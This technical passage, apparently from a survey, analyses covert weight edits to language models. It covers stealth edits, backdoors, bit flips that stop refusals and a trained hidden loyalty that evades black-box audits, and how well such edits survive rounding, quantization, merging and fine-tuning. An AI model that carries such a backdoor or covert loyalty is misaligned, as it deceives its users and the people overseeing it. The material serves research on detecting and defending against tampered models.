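Real activations are not random, however. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, found directions along which nearly all of a model's activation vectors have about the same component. If this shared component is 0.6 and the vectors are otherwise random, any two of them overlap by about 0.36 instead of 0.016. A threshold can still separate the intended context, which scores 1, but the margin is smaller. The random model fits near-copies of a trigger even less well, because they share most of the trigger's text.

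### When an edit can be selective

Sutton and colleagues use a measurement instead of assuming randomness. They rewrite one neuron so that the model gives a chosen response to one exact prompt. The neuron activates roughly when the cosine similarity between the current vector and that prompt's vector is at least $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a small tolerance.

Let $q$ be the share of ordinary prompts that activate the neuron by mistake. Two ordinary prompts drawn at random both activate it with probability $q^2$. If both are close to the trigger, they must also be fairly close to each other. So $q^2$ cannot exceed $p$, the probability that two random prompts are that close:

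$$q \le \sqrt{p} = 2^{-(1+n)/2}, \qquad n = -1 - \log_2 p$$

Sutton and colleagues call $n$ the intrinsic dimension of the activations because, when the tolerance is zero, it equals $d$ for points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. At most one ordinary prompt in 1,024 activates the neuron if $n$ is 19, and at most about one in a million if $n$ is 39.

They estimated the intrinsic dimension $n$ from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. It was usually much lower than the number of entries in the vectors, and lowest in early layers. They then made 1,000 edits, one at a time, from each of two datasets. In middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the dataset activated the edited neuron. They also added a separate block to the models, with detectors for up to 4,000 prompts at once, and again found very few false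 activations. The main exception was in Mamba's early layers, where detectors often responded to each other's prompts, as the low intrinsic dimension would predict.

The low estimates may partly reflect the sample size. Twenty thousand prompts make about 200 million pairs, so if the estimates come from counting close pairs, they cannot give a finite $n$ much above 27. The resulting guarantee then cannot be stronger than about one false activation in 14,000 prompts.

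The theory also explains why a trigger word is harder to implant than a response to one prompt. The neuron needs a larger tolerance to respond to the word in different texts, so more pairs of ordinary prompts count as close, which raises $p$ and weakens the guarantee. The bound is also only an average over ordinary prompts. Near-copies of the trigger are rare on Wikipedia, so an edit could respond to all of them and still satisfy the bound.

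### Properties that lie along single directions

A rank-one edit is enough if one direction in the model's activations represents the trigger and another produces the behavior. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction largely determines whether a chat model refuses a harmful request.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether this also holds for triggers. They trained linear classifiers, which score a vector along one direction, to tell triggered contexts from untriggered ones just before the last MLP layer. The classifiers were more than 96 percent accurate in all three models, where guessing would give 50 percent. But when the trigger was in text the agent came across while working, classifiers did better than chance even on contexts that ended before the trigger. Some of the accuracy therefore came from the surrounding text, and the figure overstates how well one direction identifies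 the trigger itself.

A direction that reveals a property does not necessarily control it. When Drake and Eberstadt removed a model's misalignment direction, about half of its misaligned answers remained. After Coalson and colleagues altered one model, it stopped refusing even though its internal sign of refusal was nearly as strong as before. Single directions explain why rank-one edits work as well as they do, but many behaviors probably depend on more than one direction.

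### Fine-tuning with very few numbers

In research on fine-tuning, "intrinsic dimension" means something else. Instead of adjusting every weight, the developer adjusts a short list of numbers $z$, and a fixed random matrix $M$ spreads them over the whole model:

$$w = w_0 + Mz$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters that can achieve most of what full training would. Li and colleagues measured it for neural networks in 2018. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta argued that low intrinsic dimension explains why fine-tuning language models is so effective.

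TinyLoRA, the method that trained 13 numbers, took this idea further. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, training a single number raised Qwen3-8B's score on school mathematics problems by about 5 points, to 82 percent. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Because larger models needed fewer trained numbers, the paper suggests that trillion-weight models may need only a handful for many tasks.

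With so few numbers to set, training does not need gradients. *How Low Can You Go* describes a program that tries values, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next values. This search would be impractical for millions of numbers, but in tests on ten models it generally matched or exceeded reinforcement learning for adapters with up to four trained numbers. When the program trained for accuracy on each model's single most likely answer, the models with 7 to 8 billion weights passed reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 generated answers on average, compared with 101,000 for reinforcement learning.

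The lead over reinforcement learning was mainly in Qwen models. Like the TinyLoRA results, these results show that a few numbers can bring out an existing ability, but not that they can store something new.

### The Lazarus theorem

Zeng and colleagues prove a result closer to a covert edit. Under certain conditions, rewriting $P$ neurons in the last MLP layer is enough to make a model write any chosen text of $P$ tokens in a specified context. The theorem assumes that the model always picks its most likely token. It also needs the following conditions, the third only to limit side effects.

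| Condition | Meaning | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Linear independence | No position's input vector is a combination of the other positions' vectors | The text has more tokens than the residual stream has numbers, or the vectors at two positions are identical |
| Reachable tokens | For every token in the text, some vector in the residual stream gives it the highest score | The token's row in the unembedding matrix is an average of other tokens' rows |
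| Separability | For each position, one direction gives a positive score there and a negative score at the other positions and on ordinary inputs | An ordinary input closely resembles the triggered one |

The side effects also depend on how dormant the neurons were. If switching them off changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs by an average KL divergence of at most $\kappa$, the edit can keep the average total variation distance from the original model below

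$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the editor likes. For a $\kappa$ of 0.001, the first term is 2.2 percentage points.

The proof relies on the gate. Suppose a neuron's gate score is 1 at the intended position and −1 everywhere else. Multiplying the gate weights by eight changes these scores to 8 and −8, and silu turns them into about 8 and −0.003. Large enough weights can separate the intended position from the others nearly completely, even when the original margin is thin.

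Linear independence is easy to satisfy when the command has seven tokens and the vectors have thousands of entries. Reachability can fail for some tokens. For example, if a token's row is the average of two others, its score is always the average of their scores, so it can never be the highest.

Separability is the most doubtful condition. The linear classifiers' results are encouraging, but their task was easier because they could place their threshold anywhere, while the theorem requires it to be at zero, and they did not have to distinguish one position in the command from the next. The Nemotron edit calculated from a formula, which had a KL divergence of 2.82, shows the practical difficulty. The formula reduced the neurons' average response to ordinary inputs but did not force every score below zero. Zeng and colleagues explain that gates fitted this way can stay slightly active on ordinary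 inputs, and that large output weights amplify this activity.

The guarantee on side effects also covers only the finite set of ordinary inputs used to check separability and dormancy, not every prompt a user might type. The theorem assumes that the MLP layer's output goes straight into the residual stream. The method worked on Gemma even though Gemma rescales that output first.

In other ways, the experiments did better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem applies to one triggered context, and its extension to several contexts uses a separate set of neurons for each. But in Nemotron, the same seven neurons worked in nearly all of about 1,000 triggered test sessions, presumably because triggered contexts have similar vectors. Whether a text of $P$ tokens needs $P$ neurons is also unclear. Zeng and colleagues prove that it does, but only under another strong assumption, and they note that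 length alone does not determine the minimum number of neurons.

### How much a few changes can specify

A simple counting argument limits what an edit can do, however cleverly someone chooses it. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights is stored as 128 billion bits. The number of ways to choose 25 of them to flip is

$$\binom{128 \times 10^9}{25} \approx 2^{839}$$

Making 25 flips can produce at most $2^{839}$ different edited models, so the choice of model can convey at most about 840 bits, or 105 bytes. Specifying an arbitrary token from the gpt-oss vocabulary of 201,088 takes 17.6 bits, so 25 flips can encode at most about 47 arbitrary tokens.

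The table extends the calculation to other edits of a model this size, which has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream and 14,336 neurons per layer. It doesn't count the small amount of information in the choice of which neuron or matrix to edit.

| Change | Most information it can convey (bits) | Equivalent in arbitrary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One bit flip | 37 | 2 |
| 13 trained 16-bit numbers | 208 | 11 |
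| 25 bit flips | 839 | 47 |
| One gated neuron | 196,608 | about 11,000 |
| Rank-one update | 294,912 | about 16,700 |

The information limit matters for bit flips and the smallest adapters, but it is far too high to be useful for neurons. One neuron has room for about 11,000 tokens' worth of information. However, it can only add multiples of one vector, so the Lazarus construction needs a whole neuron for each token.

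The 25 flips therefore cannot supply most of the information in a behavior more complex than a few dozen arbitrary tokens. Usually the model already contains that information, as when a model that has stopped refusing gives harmful answers. It can also come from the prompt or from whatever an agent downloads after a short command.

The false answers that Guo and colleagues implanted about the first president fit this account. Before any flips, Qwen3-8B's average probabilities implied about 11 bits of information per token for Harrison's name and 22 for "Sakiko". Harrison's name took one flip to implant, and "Sakiko" took eight.

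### Behaviors in order of what they demand

This table lists behaviors from simplest to most demanding. The last two columns give the smallest change that has produced each one in a language model, among the studies discussed here.

| Behavior | What it requires | Smallest demonstrated change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | The same tokens every time | Six or seven neurons | Zeng and colleagues |
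| Changed label | One token that overrides the evidence in each input | One neuron, or 6,144 weights | Liu and colleagues |
| Response to a concept | Recognizing a subject in any wording | An edit based on the rank-one method | Grimes and colleagues |
| Broad disposition | A tendency that shows in many different answers | 5 to 25 bit flips to stop refusals; a single rank-one adapter for general misalignment | Coalson and colleagues; Rao and colleagues |
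| Goal, such as a hidden loyalty | Recognizing opportunities, choosing suitable actions and concealing the aim | A rank-16 adapter for a narrow version; minimum unknown | *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* |

Implanting a fixed string can take an even smaller weight change if the string doesn't have to work in many contexts. Sutton and colleagues needed one neuron for a short response to one exact prompt, and Guo and colleagues needed one bit for an answer to which the model already assigned some probability.

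The size of the change does not follow the order of the table. Removing refusals took fewer changed bits than implanting a seven-token command, even though it affects answers on every harmful subject. The command was an arbitrary string that the edit had to supply token by token, whereas the model could already answer instead of refusing. The size of the change therefore seems to depend more on how much of the behavior the model already has than on how complex the behavior looks.

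A low-rank edit can still be strong. Rao and colleagues multiplied the product of the two matrices by 256 in their single rank-one adapter, compared with 2 in their rank-32 adapters.

### Hidden loyalties

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* comes closest to testing a goal. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage harmful acts that favored one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit him. Otherwise, the models were supposed to act like ordinary assistants.

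At all three sizes, the behavior appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations without the trigger conditions, and in at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. KL divergence on ordinary conversations stayed below 0.006. The selectivity depended on training examples that showed the model when not to act. Without them, a 7-billion-weight model also encouraged harmful acts in 19 percent of the conversations about other politicians.

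They also trained a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed four-word reply, using the same kind of adapter. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, but at around 1,000 examples the model also gave the reply on 21 percent of inputs without the trigger. That rate fell to 1 percent by 16,000 examples. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, which the paper attributes to the behavior's greater complexity. The comparison is rough because some of those conversations taught the models when to refuse.

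The number of training examples does not measure the size of the weight change. The study trained both behaviors with rank-16 adapters and did not try smaller ones. If the adapters covered the usual matrices of the 7-billion-weight model, each had about 40 million trained parameters. A search found no measurements of the smallest weight change that produces a hidden loyalty.

Even this model had something closer to a conditional habit than a goal it pursued across situations. When an automated tester that knew both the politician and the activating condition talked to the three main models, the behavior appeared in only 8 to 10 of 20 conversations with each. It also always took the same form, encouraging a user. A fuller loyalty would involve different actions in different settings, such as biased advice in one conversation and altered code in another.

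Counting bits does not rule out a much smaller edit. Identifying one person among 8 billion takes 33 bits, and choosing which single bit of a model's weights to flip conveys slightly more than that. If a model already had a general tendency to serve someone covertly, a tiny edit might activate that tendency and direct it toward a particular person. Results on emergent misalignment suggest that models have some broad harmful tendencies that a rank-one adapter can strengthen, but whether covert loyalty is one of them is an open question.

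## Damage to other abilities, and survival through later processing

A covert edit is of little use if it visibly damages the model or if later processing removes it. Researchers have found many examples of both in work on model editing. Some models stopped producing coherent text after an edit to a single fact, and in other cases a short round of further training undid the edit.

### How an edit reaches unrelated inputs

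A rank-one edit $uv^\top$ shifts a layer's output for every input that overlaps $v$. After $n$ such edits to one matrix, the shift for an input $x$ is

$$\Delta x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,(v_i^\top x)$$

Suppose all these vectors have length one and the $u_i$ point in unrelated directions. If $x$ overlaps each $v_i$ by 0.016, a typical value for random vectors with 4,096 entries, 100 edits shift the output by about 0.16. But if a shared component raises each overlap to 0.36, as in the earlier example, the same edits shift it by 3.6, or by as much as 36 if the $u_i$ also point the same way. ROME's covariance term reduces but does not eliminate this effect.

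An edit with a very large norm can also damage answers on every subject, because layer normalization rescales the residual stream before later layers use it. If the stream has length 10 and an edited layer adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to it, rescaling reduces the earlier contents to about a tenth of their former strength.

### Lost abilities after a handful of edits

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and two Llama models with 7 billion weights. They then tested the edited models on eight unrelated tasks, including mathematics, summarization and judging the sentiment of reviews. When they made ROME edits one after another, the scores fluctuated but tended to fall.

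Another method, KN, did far more damage. It looks for neurons that contribute to a known fact and adds word vectors to their weights. A single KN edit changed less than 1 percent of the weights in the first Llama model, yet the model's scores fell to nearly zero on every task. Zeng and colleagues also rewrote a few neurons but did much less harm, probably because they chose dormant ones.

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive changes to the weights, which make the model fit the edited facts too closely. They measured how much GPT-2 XL's edited matrix changed as ROME edits accumulated.

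| ROME edits in a row | Sum of absolute changes | Entries changed by more than 7.7% (%) | Entries changed by more than 17.1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2 | 28.9 |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4 | 46.2 |
| 15 | 63,248 | 72.8 | 52.2 |

They also kept only the 40 percent of entries with the largest relative change and reset the rest to their old values. The edits kept more than 94 percent of their measured performance, and the models did better on most of the other tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. More than half of the entries in a ROME edit therefore seem to contribute little to the new fact. Resetting them reduces the number of changed weights, but the remaining change is generally no longer rank one.

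### Collapse after a single edit

A single ROME edit sometimes destroys a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-J could no longer write coherent text after an edit to teach it that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

To measure how often a single edit makes a model collapse, researchers applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences, counting anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Of 21,919 ROME edits, 77 caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B, which is below 0.4 percent in each model. Single KN edits caused frequent collapses. MEMIT and two other methods caused none, and neither did ROME on a second dataset.

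These scores are from the worst case for each model. The tests cover physical common sense (PIQA), choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) and predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA).

| Model | Version | PIQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | unedited | 70.8 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 68 |
| GPT-2 XL | one ROME edit | 52.7 | 25.7 | 0.0 | 179,838 |
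| GPT-J | unedited | 75.4 | 49.5 | 61.4 | 50 |
| GPT-J | one ROME edit | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 184,391 |
| Llama 2 7B | unedited | 78.5 | 57.1 | 68.1 | 37 |
| Llama 2 7B | one ROME edit | 50.9 | 26.1 | 0.1 | 7,751 |

Random guessing would score 50 percent on PIQA and 25 percent on HellaSwag, so the collapsed models had lost nearly all of these abilities.

### A mismatch in the code

The collapses came from ROME's software and not from its formula. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that the program used two different keys for the same subject. One was the average key $\bar k$, taken with random text in front of the subject. The other, $k_u$, came from the prompt with nothing in front. The formula divides the update by $\bar k^\top C^{-1} \bar k$, but the program divided it by

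$$\bar k^\top C^{-1} k_u$$

The correct denominator is always positive because $C$ is an invertible covariance matrix. The mixed version can be close to zero if the two keys point in very different directions. For example, let $C$ be the identity, $\bar k = (1, 0)$ and $k_u = (0.01, 1)$. The denominator is then 0.01 instead of 1. The edit still adds exactly the intended change for $k_u$, so the model gives the new answer to the test prompt, but it adds 100 times that change for the key $(1, 0)$.

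In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 12.78 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that caused a collapse. The numerator differed much less. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all collapses involved a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can't receive information from any other token, and in these models its vectors are quite different from those at later positions. Llama 2 avoids this problem because its software puts a special token in front of every input. Its 21 collapses involved subjects ending in a period, such as names ending in "Jr.", and the researchers did not find out why.

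Using the average key throughout prevented the collapses. Among edits that had previously caused GPT-2 XL to collapse, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. However, the edits now changed the fact in only 5 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL, 31 percent in GPT-J and 19 percent in Llama 2, because the test prompts still began with the subject. Adding random text before the prompts raised the success rate to between 91 and 100 percent.

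Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, independently found the same mistake. They compared the original and corrected programs on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first making each edit to a fresh copy of the model, then making all the edits in a row to a single copy.

| Program | Edits | New answer preferred (%) | On paraphrases (%) | True answer preferred for related subjects (%) |
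|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | separate | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| Corrected | separate | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| Original | in a row | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| Corrected | in a row | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

The correction removed the sudden collapse, and nearly all 5,000 facts stayed in place. It did not stop the gradual damage to related facts, which scored 21 points lower than with separate edits. The original program's scores resemble those that Meng and colleagues got after 10,000 ROME edits in a row, so the coding mistake may also explain part of that earlier failure.

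### A few edits compared with thousands

For covert behaviors, the damage from small numbers of edits matters most. In their first study, Yang and colleagues also made 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row to Llama 2 7B, excluding the kinds that cause a collapse. Perplexity rose only from 37.25 to about 37.5. Accuracy fell from 78.5 to 78.0 percent on PIQA and from 18.6 to 17.3 percent on a set of factual questions.

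Editing the same 107 facts with MEMIT did much more harm. Perplexity rose to 99.8, and the score on factual questions fell to 1.2 percent. Fine-tuning on each fact in turn ruined the model, as did MEND, which trains a second network to propose weight changes. The damage from a given number of edits therefore depends heavily on the method.

Gu and colleagues found a clearer decline under ROME, and similar trends in the same Llama 2 model. They used different facts and tested the model on tasks using written instructions alone, a method that may be more sensitive to small disturbances. Both groups used the same editing software, so it is not an obvious explanation for the difference.

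Implanting a backdoor changes a model more than editing one fact does, but the edits made by BadEdit and by Liu and colleagues did little damage on most general tests. A single covert edit can leave other abilities with little measurable harm, although some methods and settings cause a great deal.

### Protecting stored associations

ROME and MEMIT are designed to keep changes to ordinary outputs small. *AlphaEdit* (2024) instead restricts edits to directions that the stored keys do not use. Researchers had already used this idea to train networks on a sequence of tasks.

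Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys whose outputs the editor wants to preserve. The method finds a projection matrix $P$ that sends all of them to zero and multiplies the update by it:

$$P K_0 = 0, \qquad \hat W = W + \Delta P$$

The stored keys then keep their old outputs, whatever $\Delta$ is:

$$\hat W K_0 = W K_0 + \Delta P K_0 = W K_0$$

One way to construct $P$ is to compute $UU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space of $K_0 K_0^\top$, the set of vectors it sends to zero.

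The earlier two-dimensional example shows what this costs. The layer starts as the identity, and the editor wants the key $(1,0)$ to return $(1,1)$. Suppose $(1,1)$ is a stored key whose output has to stay the same. The only free direction is $(1,-1)$, and the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

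The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(1,1)$, and $(1,1)$ still returns $(1,1)$. But the unprotected key $(0,1)$ returns $(0,0)$ instead of $(0,1)$. If a second stored key pointed in another direction, no free direction would remain and no edit would be possible.

Real keys have more entries, but there are also far more of them. Meng and colleagues sampled 100,000 keys, several times the number of entries in each key, so few directions, if any, are likely to be completely unused. An editor then has to treat barely used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate. The protection also covers only the edited layer's output on keys like those in the sample.

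Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared the success rates of AlphaEdit and MEMIT before any further training. They used zsRE, a question dataset that requires the model to produce the new answer.

| Facts edited | GPT-J: MEMIT (%) | GPT-J: AlphaEdit (%) | GPT-2 XL: MEMIT (%) | GPT-2 XL: AlphaEdit (%) | Llama 2: MEMIT (%) | Llama 2: AlphaEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
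| 100 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 80.0 | 97.2 | 86.0 | 93.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 77.9 | 93.1 | 51.4 | 93.2 |
| 10,000 | 96.6 | 89.8 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 48.6 | 84.3 |

AlphaEdit helped most in Llama 2. In GPT-J, it made no real difference until 10,000 edits, when it did worse. Related facts in Llama 2 showed no sign of damage. On CounterFact, the model preferred the true answer for related subjects 69.0 percent of the time before editing, 76.6 percent after 100 edits and 72.4 percent after 1,000. None of these results are for a single edit, where AlphaEdit's advantage over a corrected version of ROME may be small.

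### Where standard editing tests mislead

The usual test for side effects checks whether a model's answers to a few unrelated questions stay the same after an edit, and it can miss even a collapse. After one ROME edit about the maker of a product called Motion, GPT-2 XL got a perfect score on this test, although its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA accuracy was 54.6 percent. After an edit about the location of Vanderbilt University, the model scored zero, but its perplexity and PIQA accuracy had barely changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier work overlooked collapses because it tested samples of edits or reported averages, which barely change if 77 out of 21,919 edits ruin the model.

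Tests can also exaggerate how well the edit itself works. CounterFact checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit passes if the new answer has a probability of 2 percent, the old one 1 percent and a third answer 60 percent, even though a user would almost never see the new answer. Cheng and colleagues cite this looser scoring to explain why scores fell less on CounterFact than on zsRE after further training.

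Another common practice, teacher forcing, gives the model the correct earlier tokens while testing each later one. A model that gets only the first token of a four-token answer wrong can therefore still score 75 percent, though in normal use it would continue from its own mistake. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that single edits succeeded 38.5 percent of the time under more realistic conditions, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports.

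These criticisms apply more to some of the covert edits described earlier than to others. Zeng and colleagues' tests on recorded sessions gave no credit for partly correct commands, and when the answer is a one-word label, a test has no earlier tokens of the answer to supply to the model. The low figure for fact edits is therefore not a good estimate of how often published backdoors would fail in normal use.

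### Rounding when someone saves the file

Saving a model can erase weight changes that are small compared with the gap between the values the number format can store. In bfloat16, neighboring values between 1/64 and 1/32 are $2^{-13}$ apart, or about 0.00012. The closest value to 0.02 that it can store is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416.

Adding 0.00003 to a weight of 0.0200195 gives 0.0200495. The nearest value that bfloat16 can store is still 0.0200195, so saving the weight in that format erases the change. Neighboring bfloat16 values in this range are about 0.00012 apart, and any change smaller than half that gap, or about 0.00006, disappears in the same way. A change of 0.0001 survives and becomes slightly larger, because the weight rounds up to the next value. In half precision, neighboring values in this range are only about 0.000015 apart, so even the change of 0.00003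 survives.

The gap between adjacent bfloat16 values doubles each time the weight passes a power of two. The evenly spread rank-one edit in the earlier comparison of sizes moved each entry by about 0.0001, which is enough to change a weight of 0.02 but not one of 0.04, where the gap is about 0.00024. In general, bfloat16 rounds away changes smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the weight, depending on the weight's value.

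Rounding is unlikely to erase a ROME edit like those Gu and colleagues measured, which changed a fifth of a matrix's entries by more than 7.7 percent. It is more likely to erase an edit that spreads a very small change over a whole matrix.

### Compression to fewer bits

Quantization stores weights in a format with much larger gaps between neighboring values. In the 8-bit format described in the section on bit flips, the gap is about 0.0016 for a matrix whose largest weight is 0.2. A change of 0.0001 is a sixteenth of that, so quantization seems likely to remove it.

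However, the weights start at various positions between the values of the coarser format, so adding 0.0001 pushes about 6 percent of them past a rounding boundary. Each of those moves by a full step of 0.0016 and the others do not move, so the average change is still 0.0001.

Small changes to many weights can add up in the layer's output. If a row has 14,336 entries, and the input entries all have size one and the same signs as the changes, the edit adds 1.43 to that row's output without rounding. If the rounding errors are independent, it still adds 1.43 on average after quantization, with a typical error of about 0.05. In a similar 4-bit format, the typical error would be about 0.2. A dense edit can therefore keep most of its effect on its intended input even when quantization rounds away the change in most individual weights.

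This is close to the best case, because the input matches the edit at every entry. An input that overlaps it less would receive a smaller change with the same amount of error. Quantization also disturbs the rest of the model, which may change the vector that reaches the edited layer or push a gated neuron across its threshold. Testers have to measure the compressed model to find out whether a particular edit survives.

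### Merging with another model

People also merge models by combining their weights. If someone averages an edited model with a clean one fine-tuned from the same original, the edit shrinks by half:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W + \Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}W_{\text{clean}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(W + W_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta$$

The loss in behavior can be much smaller or larger than half. In the earlier example of a neuron that promotes the word "teal", the edit raised the word's score by 11.8 and its probability from 0.1 to 99.2 percent. If a rank-one edit had produced the same increase in score, averaging would halve the increase to 5.9 and lower the probability to about 27 percent.

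A gated neuron would lose far more, because averaging halves its two sets of input weights and its output weights. If the clean model's version of the neuron contributes nothing on this input, the gate score falls from 4 to 2, the second score from 2 to 1, and the effect of each unit of activation from 1.5 to 0.75. The word's score then rises by only 1.3, and its probability is about 0.4 percent.

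Other ways of merging need not weaken the edit. One method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and adds the full difference to another model. If that model is the edited one, $\Delta$ keeps its full size, although the addition may still change how the model processes the trigger.

### Backdoors after fine-tuning

BadEdit's backdoors mostly survived fine-tuning, which is probably the most common change people make to an open model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the classification models on full sets of clean examples (67,349 for film reviews) and the other models on a general instruction dataset.

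| Backdoor | Later training | GPT-2 XL: attack success, before → after (%) | GPT-J: attack success, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | clean reviews | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 89.3 |
| News articles | clean articles | 99.95 → 99.91 | 100.0 → 85.1 |
| Mother tongue | general instructions | 99.8 → 99.9 | 99.97 → 99.85 |
| Negative opinion | general instructions | 96.4 → 82.5 | 96.9 → 84.4 |

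Classification models that had not been edited gave the attacker's label to almost none of the triggered inputs after the same training, so fine-tuning alone does not explain these rates. Backdoors that Li and colleagues implanted by training on poisoned data did much worse. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the success rate on film reviews fell from 73.7 to 22.2 percent. But that backdoor was implanted with only 15 examples and was unreliable to begin with, so the comparison is weak evidence about poisoning with more data.

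All of these results come from the two older models. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Wenjuan Li and colleagues found in tests that defenses designed for one stage of a model's life seldom worked on attacks from another. This is a reason not to rely on routine fine-tuning to repair edited weights.

### Facts after fine-tuning

Edited facts seem more fragile than BadEdit's backdoors. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used ROME to change 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, each in a separate copy. They then trained the copies on web text, on other facts, on classifying film reviews or on following instructions. For comparison, they tracked 100 facts the model had learned in its original training.

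Further training erased edited facts more often than original ones. Even an edited answer with a very high probability could disappear quickly. In one copy, an edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2 percent. That probability fell to 29.7 percent after less than half a pass through the web text used for further training, and to 4.9 percent after 1.2 passes.

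The web text did not contradict the edit, because Wen and Zhang had removed passages containing the main words of the prompt or the true answer. One likely explanation is that training changes the layers around the edit. If the key reaching the edited matrix then overlaps the edit's direction by only 70 percent, the edit adds only 70 percent of the intended change. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved models' internal vectors much farther than editing did, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's. Training may therefore weaken an edit without specifically reversing it.

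Wen and Zhang's ROME edits survived later training on short factual statements, the same format as the edits, better than they survived training on web text, film reviews or instructions.

In this study, recall of the 100 unrelated facts fell from 100 to about 80 percent immediately after editing and stayed there during further training. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Meng and colleagues, who found no such loss on randomly chosen facts. Wen and Zhang do not explain the drop. A comparison that starts after the edit leaves it out, which makes the original facts look more durable.

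### Larger batches of edited facts

Cheng and colleagues ran a larger test, with batches of 100 to 10,000 facts. After editing, they trained the models on common-sense questions, either with a LoRA adapter or by changing all the weights. These are the zsRE success rates for batches of 100.

| Model | Editing method | Before further training (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
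| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2. AlphaEdit edits were generally easier to remove than MEMIT edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses, because ordinary text hardly depends on them. If so, using those directions limits an edit's side effects but also makes the edit less durable.

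The study's exact figures may be unreliable because two of its measures conflict. It reports that LoRA training undid 25.3 percent of the successful edits after 10,000 AlphaEdit changes to GPT-J, but that the success rate in the same test fell by 39.8 points. On CounterFact, the success rate fell by less than the share of edits lost. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, 22.4 percent of the successful ones later failed, but overall success fell by only 4.8 points from 99.1 percent. Newly successful edits could not have made up the difference, because fewer than 1 percent had failed before. Either the two measures use different criteria or some entries are wrong.

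Cheng and colleagues also tested fine-tuning as a way to remove unwanted edits. They made 100 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, then trained either the edited layers or the remaining ones. Success on CounterFact fell from 96 percent to 66 percent after training the edited layers and to 72 percent after training the others. The unedited model scored 20 percent, so fine-tuning left many edits with some effect.

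Training all the layers left success at 98 percent in this experiment, which suggests that concentrating the training on the edited layers removes more edits. But in another table in the study, success after all-layer training is between 48 and 66 percent for what appears to be the same combination of model, method and number of edits. Training only the edited layers also weakened the model's performance on the common-sense questions, where it scored 65.4 percent instead of 81.7 percent.

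Removing an edit does not necessarily restore the old answer. When the Windows Mobile edit faded, "Intel" became the most likely answer, and "Microsoft" did not return to the top three. One of Cheng and colleagues' edits changed a person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning, the model answered London. A suspect model that stops giving the implanted answer after fine-tuning may therefore still get the question wrong.

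## What traces a small change leaves, and how well it is detected

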